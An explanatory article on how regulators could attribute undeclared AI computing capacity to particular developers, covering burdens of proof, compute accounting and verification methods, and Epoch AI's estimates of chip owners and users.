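# Attributing unexplained computing capacity to AI developers

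## Computing capacity, developers and the burden of proof

In artificial intelligence (AI) regulation, attribution means establishing that a particular company or state owns, controls or uses a given stock of computing capacity. It matters because some laws place duties on a developer, the organisation that trains an AI model, once the training exceeds a set amount of computation. Outsiders can often estimate how many chips a place holds, but it is harder for them to establish who owns the chips and who ran what on them.

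Suppose an agency estimates from import records, power supply and satellite images that one region's data centres hold 300,000 AI chips, give or take 30,000, but companies have declared only 200,000. At least 70,000 chips, and more likely about 100,000, are then undeclared. The region has unexplained capacity because the estimate exceeds the declarations by more than its margin of error. One large developer rents 120,000 chips there and has declared them all. May a rule treat the roughly 100,000 undeclared chips as the developer's unless the developer shows that they are not?

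### Why regulators count chips

The agency counts chips because they are the easiest input to an AI model to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free, and nobody can recall them once they have spread. A chip is a physical object, so one person's use of it prevents another's, and whoever holds it can exclude others. Large AI data centres are detectable because their thousands of chips draw megawatts of power and need heavy cooling. A chip's speed is measurable, and a handful of firms dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that governments could use these properties to see who is building what, to steer computing power towards some uses and away from others, and to enforce rules. Their proposals include mandatory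 reports from cloud companies and developers, and an international registry of chips. Declared capacity, which is the capacity that a company or state has reported as its own or as in its use, requires a reporting system of this kind.

Sastry and colleagues granted that finding an AI data centre does not identify the models inside it. To identify them, the owners would have to monitor and report what their customers do, which raises privacy concerns. They would also have to separate AI work from the other work that most data centres host.

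Lawyers have been similarly careful about how much to infer from computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article on rules that apply above a set amount of training computation, recommends treating such a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. A presumption about unexplained chips would go much further, because it would infer someone's conduct from a measurement of hardware.

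### Capacity is not use

"Compute" can mean computing hardware or the amount of computation that the hardware has performed. The amount is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's rate in FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed. For example, the developer Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) a language model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words), with 23.4 billion parameters active for each token. At the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, this first stage of training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

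Capacity is the computation that a set of chips could do per second, whether or not anyone uses it. Nvidia rates its H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Without sparsity the figure is half that, about 1,979 trillion, as Tübingen ML Cloud's specification sheet *H100* states. If a company declared its capacity using one of these figures and an agency estimated it using the other, their totals would differ by a factor of two even if no chips were hidden.

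Analysts convert chips of different makes into H100-equivalents (H100e) so that they can add them up. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides each chip's rated 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures speed rather than the number of chips. For example, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the Memphis data centre at 276,000 H100e, while company statements about its hardware add up to about 230,000 chips.

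Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that a workload achieves. For the training of language models, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the standard formula:

utilization = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ rated FLOP per second

The rated speed must match the number format in use. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, for which an H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second without sparsity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an average of 558 trillion per chip on a cluster of 128 H100s, a utilization of 56%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta achieved between 38% and 43% using up to 16,384 chips at once.

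The range matters when inferring what models a set of chips could have trained. On 10,000 H100s, a 16-bit run of Beam's size would take about ten days at 40% utilization and about twenty at 20%. If the 100,000 unexplained chips of the imagined region were H100s, they could do it in a day, but they could also have sat unused all year. Epoch AI estimates that even working data centres draw an average of only 60–80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

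### Who stands behind a chip

Different companies can own, use and house the same chips. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates at 1.019 million H100e, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe, a data centre company, operates the facility, and Oracle holds a 15-year lease on the site, according to The Decoder. A press report that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes names Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital as the site's owners. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft has taken over a construction project next door that OpenAI declined, so location alone does not show which developer uses the chips.

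Six parties need separate names. The table gives an example of each and lists the records that party would normally hold, based on ordinary business practice rather than any particular law.

| Party | What it does | Example | Records it would normally hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Holds title to the hardware | Oracle at Abilene | Purchase and delivery papers |
| Data centre operator | Runs the building, its power and its cooling | Crusoe at Abilene | Electricity readings, site access logs |
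| Compute provider | Rents out capacity | Oracle, to OpenAI | Customer contracts, bills, account logs |
| Tenant | Holds a contract for capacity | Microsoft, when it rents from smaller cloud companies | Its own leases and subleases |
| Developer | Trains the model | OpenAI | Training logs |
| Ultimate parent | Sits at the top of a corporate group's chain of ownership | Alphabet, for Google DeepMind | Group accounts, list of subsidiaries |

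A company that rents computing capacity does not necessarily use it to develop AI. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft acquires some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to customers, so a contract in Microsoft's name may be weak evidence of who trained a model. Similarly, a finding about a parent company does not necessarily apply to its AI developer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), much of the capacity Google owns is unavailable to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other products.

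The user of a site can also change while the hardware stays the same. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to take the whole capacity of Colossus 1, whose chips belong to SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic moved in around 1 June. In a satellite image of 15 June, its analysts saw no major change to the site since February. Observers could not have told from above that a different developer was using one of the world's larger stocks of AI chips. The public knows about the change because the companies announced it.

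The deal transferred use of the data center more clearly than control of it. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company reserves the right to reclaim the compute if a customer's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, read this as a new supply risk for Anthropic. A rule that attributes capacity to whoever "controls" it would have to specify whether such a reserved right counts as control. Attribution is harder still for the neighbouring Colossus 2. It has one owner, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users as of August 2026: Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself.

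### Existence, regulated use and identity

Because so many parties are involved, the agency's claim about its region contains three separate findings, and one can be right while another is wrong. The first is that undeclared chips exist. The second is that somebody used them for regulated work, such as a training run above a legal threshold. The third is that the named developer used them for that work.

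Suppose inspectors later trace all 100,000 chips and find that a compute provider imported them without filing a declaration. Of these, 60,000 were waiting for a grid connection, and the provider had rented the rest to a film studio and a drug company. The agency was right that the chips existed, but it would have been wrong to conclude that they were used for regulated work or to attribute them to the developer, which never had access to any of them.

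If the provider had instead rented the 40,000 working chips to a little-known laboratory that trained a very large model on them, the agency would have been right about the chips and right that regulated work took place, but a penalty on the named developer would have fallen on the wrong company. If the named developer had been the secret customer but had used the chips only to run a finished model for its users, the agency would have identified the right company, but a rule on training would not have covered the work. Findings about who used the chips and whether that use was regulated both depend on the chips existing, but neither finding follows from the other.

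Claims about existence, regulated use and identity also rest on different evidence. Customs data, power lines and cooling equipment help establish that the computing capacity exists. An investigator needs workload records to establish regulated use, and contracts, payments and account logs to establish identity. A sharper satellite image might reduce the agency's error from 30,000 chips to 10,000, but it would not help identify the tenant.

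The named developer is a tempting candidate because it rents 60% of the chips that companies chose to declare. Its share of the undeclared chips may differ, depending on why companies did not declare them, and the agency does not know the reason.

### Presumptions and burdens

Courts often have to decide cases on incomplete facts, and the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. The burden of producing evidence is the duty to present enough evidence for a tribunal to take a claim seriously. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the tribunal, which in most civil cases means showing that the claim is more likely true than not. Whoever makes the claim ordinarily starts with both burdens. If the agency had narrowed the possible users of the missing chips to three equally likely companies, its claim against each would fail, because a one-in-three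 chance is less than even.

A rebuttable presumption treats one fact as true once someone has proved another, unless the affected party shows otherwise. In the textbook example, once a sender proves that a letter was correctly addressed and posted, the court treats it as delivered until the addressee brings evidence that it never came. Under a similar presumption for the region, proof that capacity there is unexplained and that the developer rents there would be enough to presume that the developer used the missing chips.

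The presumption's effect on the developer depends on which burden it shifts. Under Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case ordinarily shifts only the burden of producing evidence. The developer would have to produce some evidence, perhaps its contracts and a sworn statement that it used no other chips in the region, and the agency would still have to persuade the tribunal. A statute can go further and shift the burden of persuasion too. The developer would then have to convince the tribunal that it did not use the chips, and would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

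A conclusive presumption cannot be rebutted. English law, for example, conclusively presumes that a child under ten cannot commit a crime, however mature the child is proved to be. Such a rule is worded as a rule of evidence but works as a rule of liability. In the region, it would make a large tenant liable for its neighbours' undeclared chips, whoever used them.

Under adverse inference, by contrast, when a party refuses a request for evidence it holds, the tribunal may infer that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. The tribunal is usually free to decide whether to draw the inference. The burden of persuasion does not shift, and the tribunal weighs the inference along with the other evidence. The strength of the inference depends on whether the party could have produced what was requested. A tribunal may fairly wonder why a developer withholds its own rental contracts, but it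 can infer nothing from the developer's failure to produce the customer list of a provider it has never dealt with.

### Four questions for any rule

These tools combine in many ways, and rules that look alike can treat the affected party very differently. Four questions bring the differences out:

1. What fact triggers the presumption?
2. What fact does the rule then presume?
3. Who must answer?
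4. What evidence rebuts it?

Suppose a rule presumed that a company still controls 10,000 chips if a customs record shows that it imported them. This is a small inference from the record. The company would have to answer, and it could do so with a bill of sale, a lease or a certificate of disposal. Importers normally have these papers on file, so an honest company could clear itself in an afternoon.

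The same questions apply to the rule that would catch the developer. Its trigger is a regional total plus the fact that the developer rents in the region. From these, the agency would presume that the developer used the missing chips, perhaps for regulated training as well, so proof that the chips exist would stand in for proof of who used them and of regulated use. The developer must then rebut this. It can show its contracts for the 120,000 chips it declared, but those contain nothing about the other 100,000. The missing chips' purchase papers, customer contracts and account logs would settle the matter, but they belong to an owner and a provider whom the agency has not found.

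## How unexplained capacity is measured

A known data centre may have done more computing than its users declared, or somebody may be running a data centre that nobody declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems because they call for different evidence. At a known site, investigators can compare how much computing the chips could have done with how much the users declared, but they have to find an unknown site first. The paper is a working paper from the research institute RAND and had not been through formal peer review. It is about states checking on each other under a treaty, but a domestic regulator would make the same calculations.

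### Accounting for a known site

The method for known sites is compute accounting. The investigator estimates how much computation the site's chips performed over some period, adds up the computation that users declared for that period, and subtracts:

remainder = (chips × rated speed × time × utilization) − declared computation

The remainder needs explaining only if it is larger than the error of the estimate. If it is, it is then compared with the amount the rule specifies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre's operator can use this argument to demonstrate compliance, by showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

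Declared work also needs checking, since a user with something to hide can overstate it until it accounts for everything the chips did. Baker and colleagues would have the developer hand over its training data, code and saved intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would then re-run randomly chosen segments of the training on machines that both sides trust and see whether the results roughly match. A developer might still fabricate a record of a training run that never happened, and inspectors would need further tests to catch that. By contrast, Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check.

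### Ninety days at one site

A site with 100,000 H100e, each rated at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could do about 1.54 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at full rated speed. Its users have declared 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a rule applies to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, does the remainder leave room for a secret run above that threshold?

| Assumption about the chips | Computation performed (FLOP) | Left after declarations (FLOP) |
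|---|---|---|
| 40% utilization throughout | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 39% utilization throughout | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 35% utilization throughout | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 40%, but a tenth of the chips serve users at 10% | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 40%, but the chips stand idle a fifth of the time | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | Nothing |

The remainder is large enough for such a run at 40% utilization but not at 35%. Each percentage point of utilization adds about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the remainder. The unexplained computation is equivalent to the work of about 19,000 chips in the first row and about 7,000 in the third, although the site, period and declarations are the same.

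Outsiders are unlikely to know the site's utilization to within a few percentage points. Meta's reported range for Llama 3, 38% to 43%, would leave between 0.8 and 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP unexplained here, which includes values both below and above the threshold. That range also comes from only one company training one family of models. Baker and colleagues put utilization across all kinds of AI work anywhere from below 1% to around 90%.

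The number format matters even more. If the site trained in 16-bit numbers, at half the 8-bit speed assumed here, 40% utilization would yield only 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The declared total would then exceed the estimate, and the investigator would have to ask how the users could have done that much computing.

### Measuring instead of assuming

Baker and colleagues set out three ways to put instruments behind the estimate. The simplest is to count chip-hours. Electricity meters on the units that feed each server show when its chips were active, which removes the error from idle time in the last row of the table. The investigator then works out how many of those hours the declared work needed:

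chip-hours explained = declared computation ÷ (rated computation per hour × utilization)

If every chip was active for the full 90 days, the site used 216 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, the declarations account for about 175 million of them, leaving 41 million unexplained.

Utilization is still in the formula, and Baker and colleagues would set it high, at the best that a competent operator could achieve on that kind of work, so that an operator couldn't gain hidden capacity by running its chips more efficiently than the investigator assumed. But this can make an honest operator with mediocre software appear to be hiding capacity. If the site ran at 32.5% utilization and declared all 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP it performed, an investigator assuming 40% would still find the same 41 million chip-hours missing. The measurement therefore can't distinguish an inefficient site with no secrets from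 an efficient one that hid a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Baker and colleagues recognise the risk of false alarms and suggest basing the assumption on what similar clusters have achieved, and giving operators technical help to reach it. They still call a high assumption "conservative" because it makes cheating harder to miss. For a rule that would make a company answer for unexplained capacity, a low assumption would be the cautious choice because it reduces the risk of wrongful accusation. A regulator that used the treaty method without lowering the assumption would accept the same risk of false alarms.

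The second method estimates the number of operations from electricity use. Sensors record the chips' power draw, and the investigator multiplies it, moment by moment, by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy:

operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per unit of energy(t) dt

The second factor is hard to determine. It varies with the type of operation, the number format, the temperature and the chip's clock speed, and power rises faster than clock speed. A power record may therefore fit several workloads with different operation counts, and an operator could report one with fewer operations than it actually ran. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers, where the first could have done 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and the second could have done 200 of task A or 100 of task B. An operator could claim the 100-operation task on each server after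 running the 200-operation task on each. They propose rejecting any combination of claims that would have been a wasteful way to assign the work.

The third method is to look for a workload's physical signature, such as the pattern of its power draw or data traffic over time. Hours whose pattern matches a verified workload count as explained, so the investigator needs no figure for utilization. But someone has to establish the expected pattern, either by running the workload on similar trusted hardware or, as Scher and Thiergart propose, by letting inspectors see the code briefly while they record a baseline. An operator might also fit the declared work into fewer hours while preserving its signature. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs under cooperative conditions, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested such software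 against users who disguise their work.

Sensor placement is also a compromise between precision and the number of devices. A few standard meters can cover a whole building, but their readings include power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, which the investigator must subtract. Measuring each chip precisely could require thousands of devices, each inserted between a chip and its power supply. Baker and colleagues conclude that external sensors suit rules under which a modest share of undeclared use matters little.

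A counter inside the hardware would avoid much of this inference. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. That processor could certify, for example, that a model took fewer than a given number of FLOP without disclosing the exact number. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against someone determined to cheat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them. He cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

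### Operations that the chip does twice

Even a perfect count of operations can differ from an honest declaration. Storing the intermediate results of training takes memory, so training software often discards them and recomputes them when they are needed again. Model FLOP counts only the operations that the model requires, while hardware FLOP includes the repeats. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of substantial recomputation. Both numbers are correct, and the difference of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not mean that the operator hid anything.

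Their ratio of 1.5 is somewhat high. The usual count of six operations per parameter per token includes two for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and four for the backward pass, which calculates how to correct it. Repeating the entire forward pass once brings the total to eight, a ratio of 1.33.

The investigator has to decide how much recomputation to allow for. At the 90-day site, a ratio of 1.5 would mean that the hardware performed 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the declared 5.0 × 10²⁶. If the investigator made no allowance, the sensors would show an excess of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP even though every declaration was true. But with an allowance of 1.5, an operator that avoided recomputation could hide 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of other work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on a maximum ratio in advance and that operators stay within it. A maximum of one would remove the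 ambiguity but make training substantially less efficient.

The 40% utilization in the table counts only the operations the model needs, so it can be compared with declarations that count the same way. For a site that recomputes at Scher and Thiergart's ratio, the corresponding hardware utilization, which also counts the recomputed operations, is 60%. If an agency took the 60% from its sensors and subtracted the users' model FLOP, it would report 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP as unexplained, more than three times the figure in the first row.

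### Finding sites that nobody declared

These methods only work at a site where the investigator can count chips or install meters. To find undeclared sites, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant advanced chips, so an authority could record chips as they leave the factory and update the record at each sale. Baker and colleagues add random inspections, from manufacture to destruction, to confirm that chips are where their owners say.

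The number of missing chips is the number that sellers delivered minus the number that inspectors have located. It includes any chips in hidden data centres, but also chips in warehouses, chips scrapped after failing, and chips that owners resold without telling anyone. Millions of chips were already in use before any registry of chips existed, and inspectors would have to reconstruct their histories.

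Electricity use is a cruder guide. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. At that rate, the 100,000 chips of the 90-day site would need about 120 megawatts, which is hard to conceal in one place. If the chips were split among twenty buildings, each building would need only about 6 megawatts, and around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate. Developers can increasingly spread a training run over distant sites, and a state determined to break an agreement might accept the extra cost.

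Estimating computing capacity from power use also requires knowing which chips are installed. Scher and Thiergart cite a gain in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, so a 6-megawatt building fitted with chips two years newer could hold about 2.6 times as much capacity. High power use also doesn't establish that the work is AI. Ansari notes that climate simulation and financial modelling can look similar in power data, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use. A regulator relying on power data alone therefore could not say how often it would mistake other work for AI training.

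Satellite images can reveal construction, cooling equipment and, in infrared, waste heat. They work best on large new campuses, and researchers have combined them with permits and company announcements to build public lists of sites. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that their dataset held 10–20% of world capacity, and in November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that its data centre hub covered about 15%. An agency that treated everything missing from such a list as unexplained would suspect more than four-fifths of the world's AI capacity, most of it in ordinary data centres that researchers had not yet mapped. The lists help to confirm that a site exists, but they cannot replace declarations. Estimates of who owns and uses the chips, which the next section covers, rest on other data.

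Inspectors can settle whether a suspect site contains chips if they know its address and have the legal power to enter. They could also examine known data centres during construction to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear plants. Baker and colleagues nevertheless class inspections, satellite images and suppliers' documents as supplementary evidence, because a well-resourced state could evade each of them. For example, satellite images would not show a data centre under the sea, although building one would involve one of the few companies that know how, and that company's employees could reveal it.

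People are among the better sources of information about hidden sites. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 529 on Meta's list for Llama 3. These lists probably omit the people who build and maintain the data centres. Whistleblower schemes and interviews are quick to set up because they need no new technology, but their reliability depends on how few people a violator needs and how loyal those people are.

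### Why a negative is harder to prove

A developer can itself supply evidence for a positive claim, such as that it trained a particular model on particular chips. According to Baker and colleagues, verifying compliance with a rule that only requires certain work to be done takes one check, that the declared work took place as described. Verifying that a developer did no prohibited work takes four checks: that declared uses are accurate, that they comply with the rule, that known sites have no undeclared uses, and that there are no undeclared sites.

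The conclusion is only about as strong as the weakest of these checks, since a violator will choose the route where detection is least likely. A violator could also combine routes. If investigators ignore anything below 10²⁶ FLOP, someone could do 0.6 × 10²⁶ in the unexplained margin of a declared site and another 0.6 × 10²⁶ at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues propose halving the limit for each check to close this gap, but at the 90-day site, 0.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be even harder to distinguish from an error in utilization.

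The more likely a search is to find a hidden site, the more an unsuccessful search lowers the chance that one exists. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden site exists, and its search would find such a site 80% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance falls to about 2%. Suppose the agency instead consults a public list covering 15% of capacity. Even assuming a hidden site is as likely to be on the list as any other, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 8.6%.

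Some negative claims are easier to prove because they concern a fixed set of machines. The operator of the 90-day site has to account for 216 million chip-hours and no more. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to avoid this accounting by connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. These chips can still answer users' text queries, but they cannot efficiently join a large training run with today's methods, regardless of how heavily they are used or how much they recompute. Better distributed training methods could undermine the restriction, and links slow enough to block training might also block services that handle images or video.

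No such limit applies to the claim that a developer used no other chips anywhere. Inspectors could re-run all its declared training and audit all the machines it rents, and still not know whether it had a contract with a provider nobody has identified. A rule that presumed it had used the missing chips would require the developer to prove that it used no chips beyond those it declared.

### What the methods reveal about the user

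The agency may make more progress by finding out who was at the other end, but hardware measurements help little with that, as the table shows.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it reveals about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours and power at a known site | How much computing took place | Which servers were busy, but not for whom |
| Physical signatures | What kind of work ran | A link to the declaring user if the work matches a declaration; otherwise no name |
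| Re-run training segments | That a declared run took place | Support for that user's claim to that run |
| Chip sales and custody records | How many chips exist and where they went | The buyer or owner, who may rent them out |
| Grid data, satellite and infrared images | That a building may hold AI chips | The location, which may lead to an operator |
| Site inspections | Which chips are present | Names in whatever contracts and logs the inspectors may read |
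| Billing records and customer checks | How many chip-hours each customer bought | The account holder at one provider |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially any of the above | The user's name, if the witness knows it and is truthful |

Billing records come closest to showing which developer is using the capacity, and customer checks can add the account holder's ultimate owners, its key staff and the stated purpose of the work. Ansari cautions that each provider sees only its own customers. A developer can divide its work among several providers, and chips that a company runs on its own premises generate no bills.

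Baker and colleagues offer one way to decide whether to suspect a cloud provider or its customer of a violation. The provider could have a duty to report violations on its machines, since it will usually notice them before an outside inspector does. A report would cast suspicion on the customer, and failing to report would count against the provider. They also mention that a treaty could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate with verification, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Both ideas resemble adverse inference because an identified party has withheld something, which is not the case when a regional estimate contains unexplained capacity.

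For ambiguous results, they propose requesting clarification first, then conducting a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, and finally imposing temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. At the 90-day site, the first request could be as small as asking for the users' training logs. From the number of tokens processed per second, the investigator could calculate whether the chips ran at 40% or 35% while doing the declared work, and could then re-run a segment of the training to check whether the logs were accurate.

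## Leased and pooled chips, and what public estimates can attribute

Outside analysts cannot read rental contracts or billing records, but they can estimate which companies own and use the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) presents a dataset that starts with the chips manufacturers sold and divides them among buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presents one that estimates how much working capacity each of five AI developers had. OpenAI has no entry among the owners, because cloud companies own nearly all the chips it uses, but it comes first among the users.

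### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the owner dataset starts with manufacturers' revenue, divides it by average prices to get the number of chips sold, and then estimates each buyer's share. Nvidia makes most of the world's AI capacity, and it has said that its four or five largest customers bring in around half of its data centre revenue. Epoch uses financial analysts' estimates to help split that revenue among named companies, and checks the split against the buyers' own capital spending. The estimated shares for 2025 were about 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle.

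Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of the chips exceeds their share of the revenue. If buyers with a share *h* of the market get a discount *d*, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06.

The other chips are easier to assign. The dataset assigns all of Google's TPU chips to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, since neither company is known to have delivered them to outside buyers by the end of 2025. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, publishes its power capacity and has published chip counts, so the estimate of its capacity, 852,000 H100e, has a 90% interval of only 811,000 to 866,000.

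Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's latest figures. Epoch AI had earlier put their share at about two-thirds. Google held the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), about a quarter of the world total.

An "owner" in this dataset need not hold legal title to every chip. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the analysts apply no strict legal or financial criteria, because they want to show which companies control the capacity. For example, they assign all of Colossus 2 to SpaceX's AI business, although outside investors own part of the site. A regulator that wrote to every owner in the dataset would miss those investors and would mostly reach cloud companies, which may know little about what their customers train.

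### What "Other" contains

The hyperscalers, SpaceX's AI business and CoreWeave account for roughly three quarters of the computing capacity Nvidia has sold. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the remaining quarter is over 3 million H100e, somewhat more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined are thought to have used.

Dozens of smaller AI cloud companies may own most of the unexplained capacity, according to Epoch AI. Another part belongs to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States champion but companies mostly own. Sovereign AI supplied 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, and other businesses and research laboratories also buy their own chips. A cloud company may own a national project, so these groups overlap and their totals cannot be added together.

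This capacity is unassigned because the analysts lack the data to divide it further. Calling it unexplained would imply that its owners had made a declaration that failed to account for it, and nobody had asked them for one. An agency could easily confuse unassigned capacity with unexplained capacity, since both appear as a large number with no company's name beside it.

A residual category also includes accounting errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until 15 April 2026 the analysts had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". The dataset therefore counted chips twice, under Oracle and under "Other", which added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the world total. An agency comparing that total with complete and honest declarations would have searched for about 1 million H100e that did not exist.

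### From developers to capacity

The September dataset counts the capacity available to a developer for research, training and running its models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) specifies that this includes rented chips that are sometimes idle, so the estimates involve no assumption about utilization. The table gives the launch edition's estimates for December 2025.

| Developer | Main source of capacity | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
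|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google's fleet | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Part of Meta's fleet | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's Colossus sites | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

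For SpaceXAI, the documentation gives a slightly higher estimate of 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest with either estimate, because SpaceX has published much of what analysts need to know about Colossus. The top of DeepMind's interval is two and a half times the bottom, so DeepMind may well have had more capacity than OpenAI.

All five developers are American. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) attributes this largely to the analysts' greater familiarity with the American industry, so the absence of Chinese developers is not evidence of how much capacity they have.

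### How the OpenAI estimate works

OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's documentation explains how its analysts converted those figures into H100e.

OpenAI's total of 1.9 gigawatts could measure either IT power, which is the peak draw of the computing equipment, or the power of the whole facility, including cooling. The analysts give IT power a 90% chance. In the other 10% of cases, they divide the figure by between 1.1 and 1.7 to remove the facility's overhead. They also allow for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way and for errors in OpenAI's total. The result is 1,950 megawatts of IT power, with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

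The next step is to work out which chips that power was running. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so the analysts assume that the capacity it added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales. They divide the added power among the models and convert each part:

H100e = (power for that model ÷ power per chip) × H100e per chip

An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, needs about 1,453 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 if they are GB200s.

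Because of that difference, the estimate also depends on the deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first use. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so a longer lag would mean that more of the 1.3 gigawatts OpenAI added in 2025 powered older chips. The analysts assume a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters. This uncertainty alone can lower the estimated capacity per megawatt by 17% or raise it by 16%. All the steps together give 1.74 million H100e, or about 890 per megawatt.

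The analysts also estimated OpenAI's capacity from its cloud spending, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. They estimated OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year and divided it by the price of renting one H100e for a year. For the end of 2025 this gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million, which is close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024 the two estimates are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, though their intervals overlap.

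The two methods agree for 2025, which is good evidence about OpenAI's total. But both start from a figure for the whole company, and neither attributes any particular building to OpenAI.

### If OpenAI had declared 1.5 million

If a law had required OpenAI to declare its capacity at the end of 2025, and it had declared 1.5 million H100e, the median estimate would have exceeded the declaration by 243,000, nearly the capacity of Colossus 1. None of that gap would count as unexplained capacity, because the declaration would be well inside the estimate's interval, whose lower end is 1.251 million. A declaration would fall below the interval only if it were almost half a million H100e less than the median.

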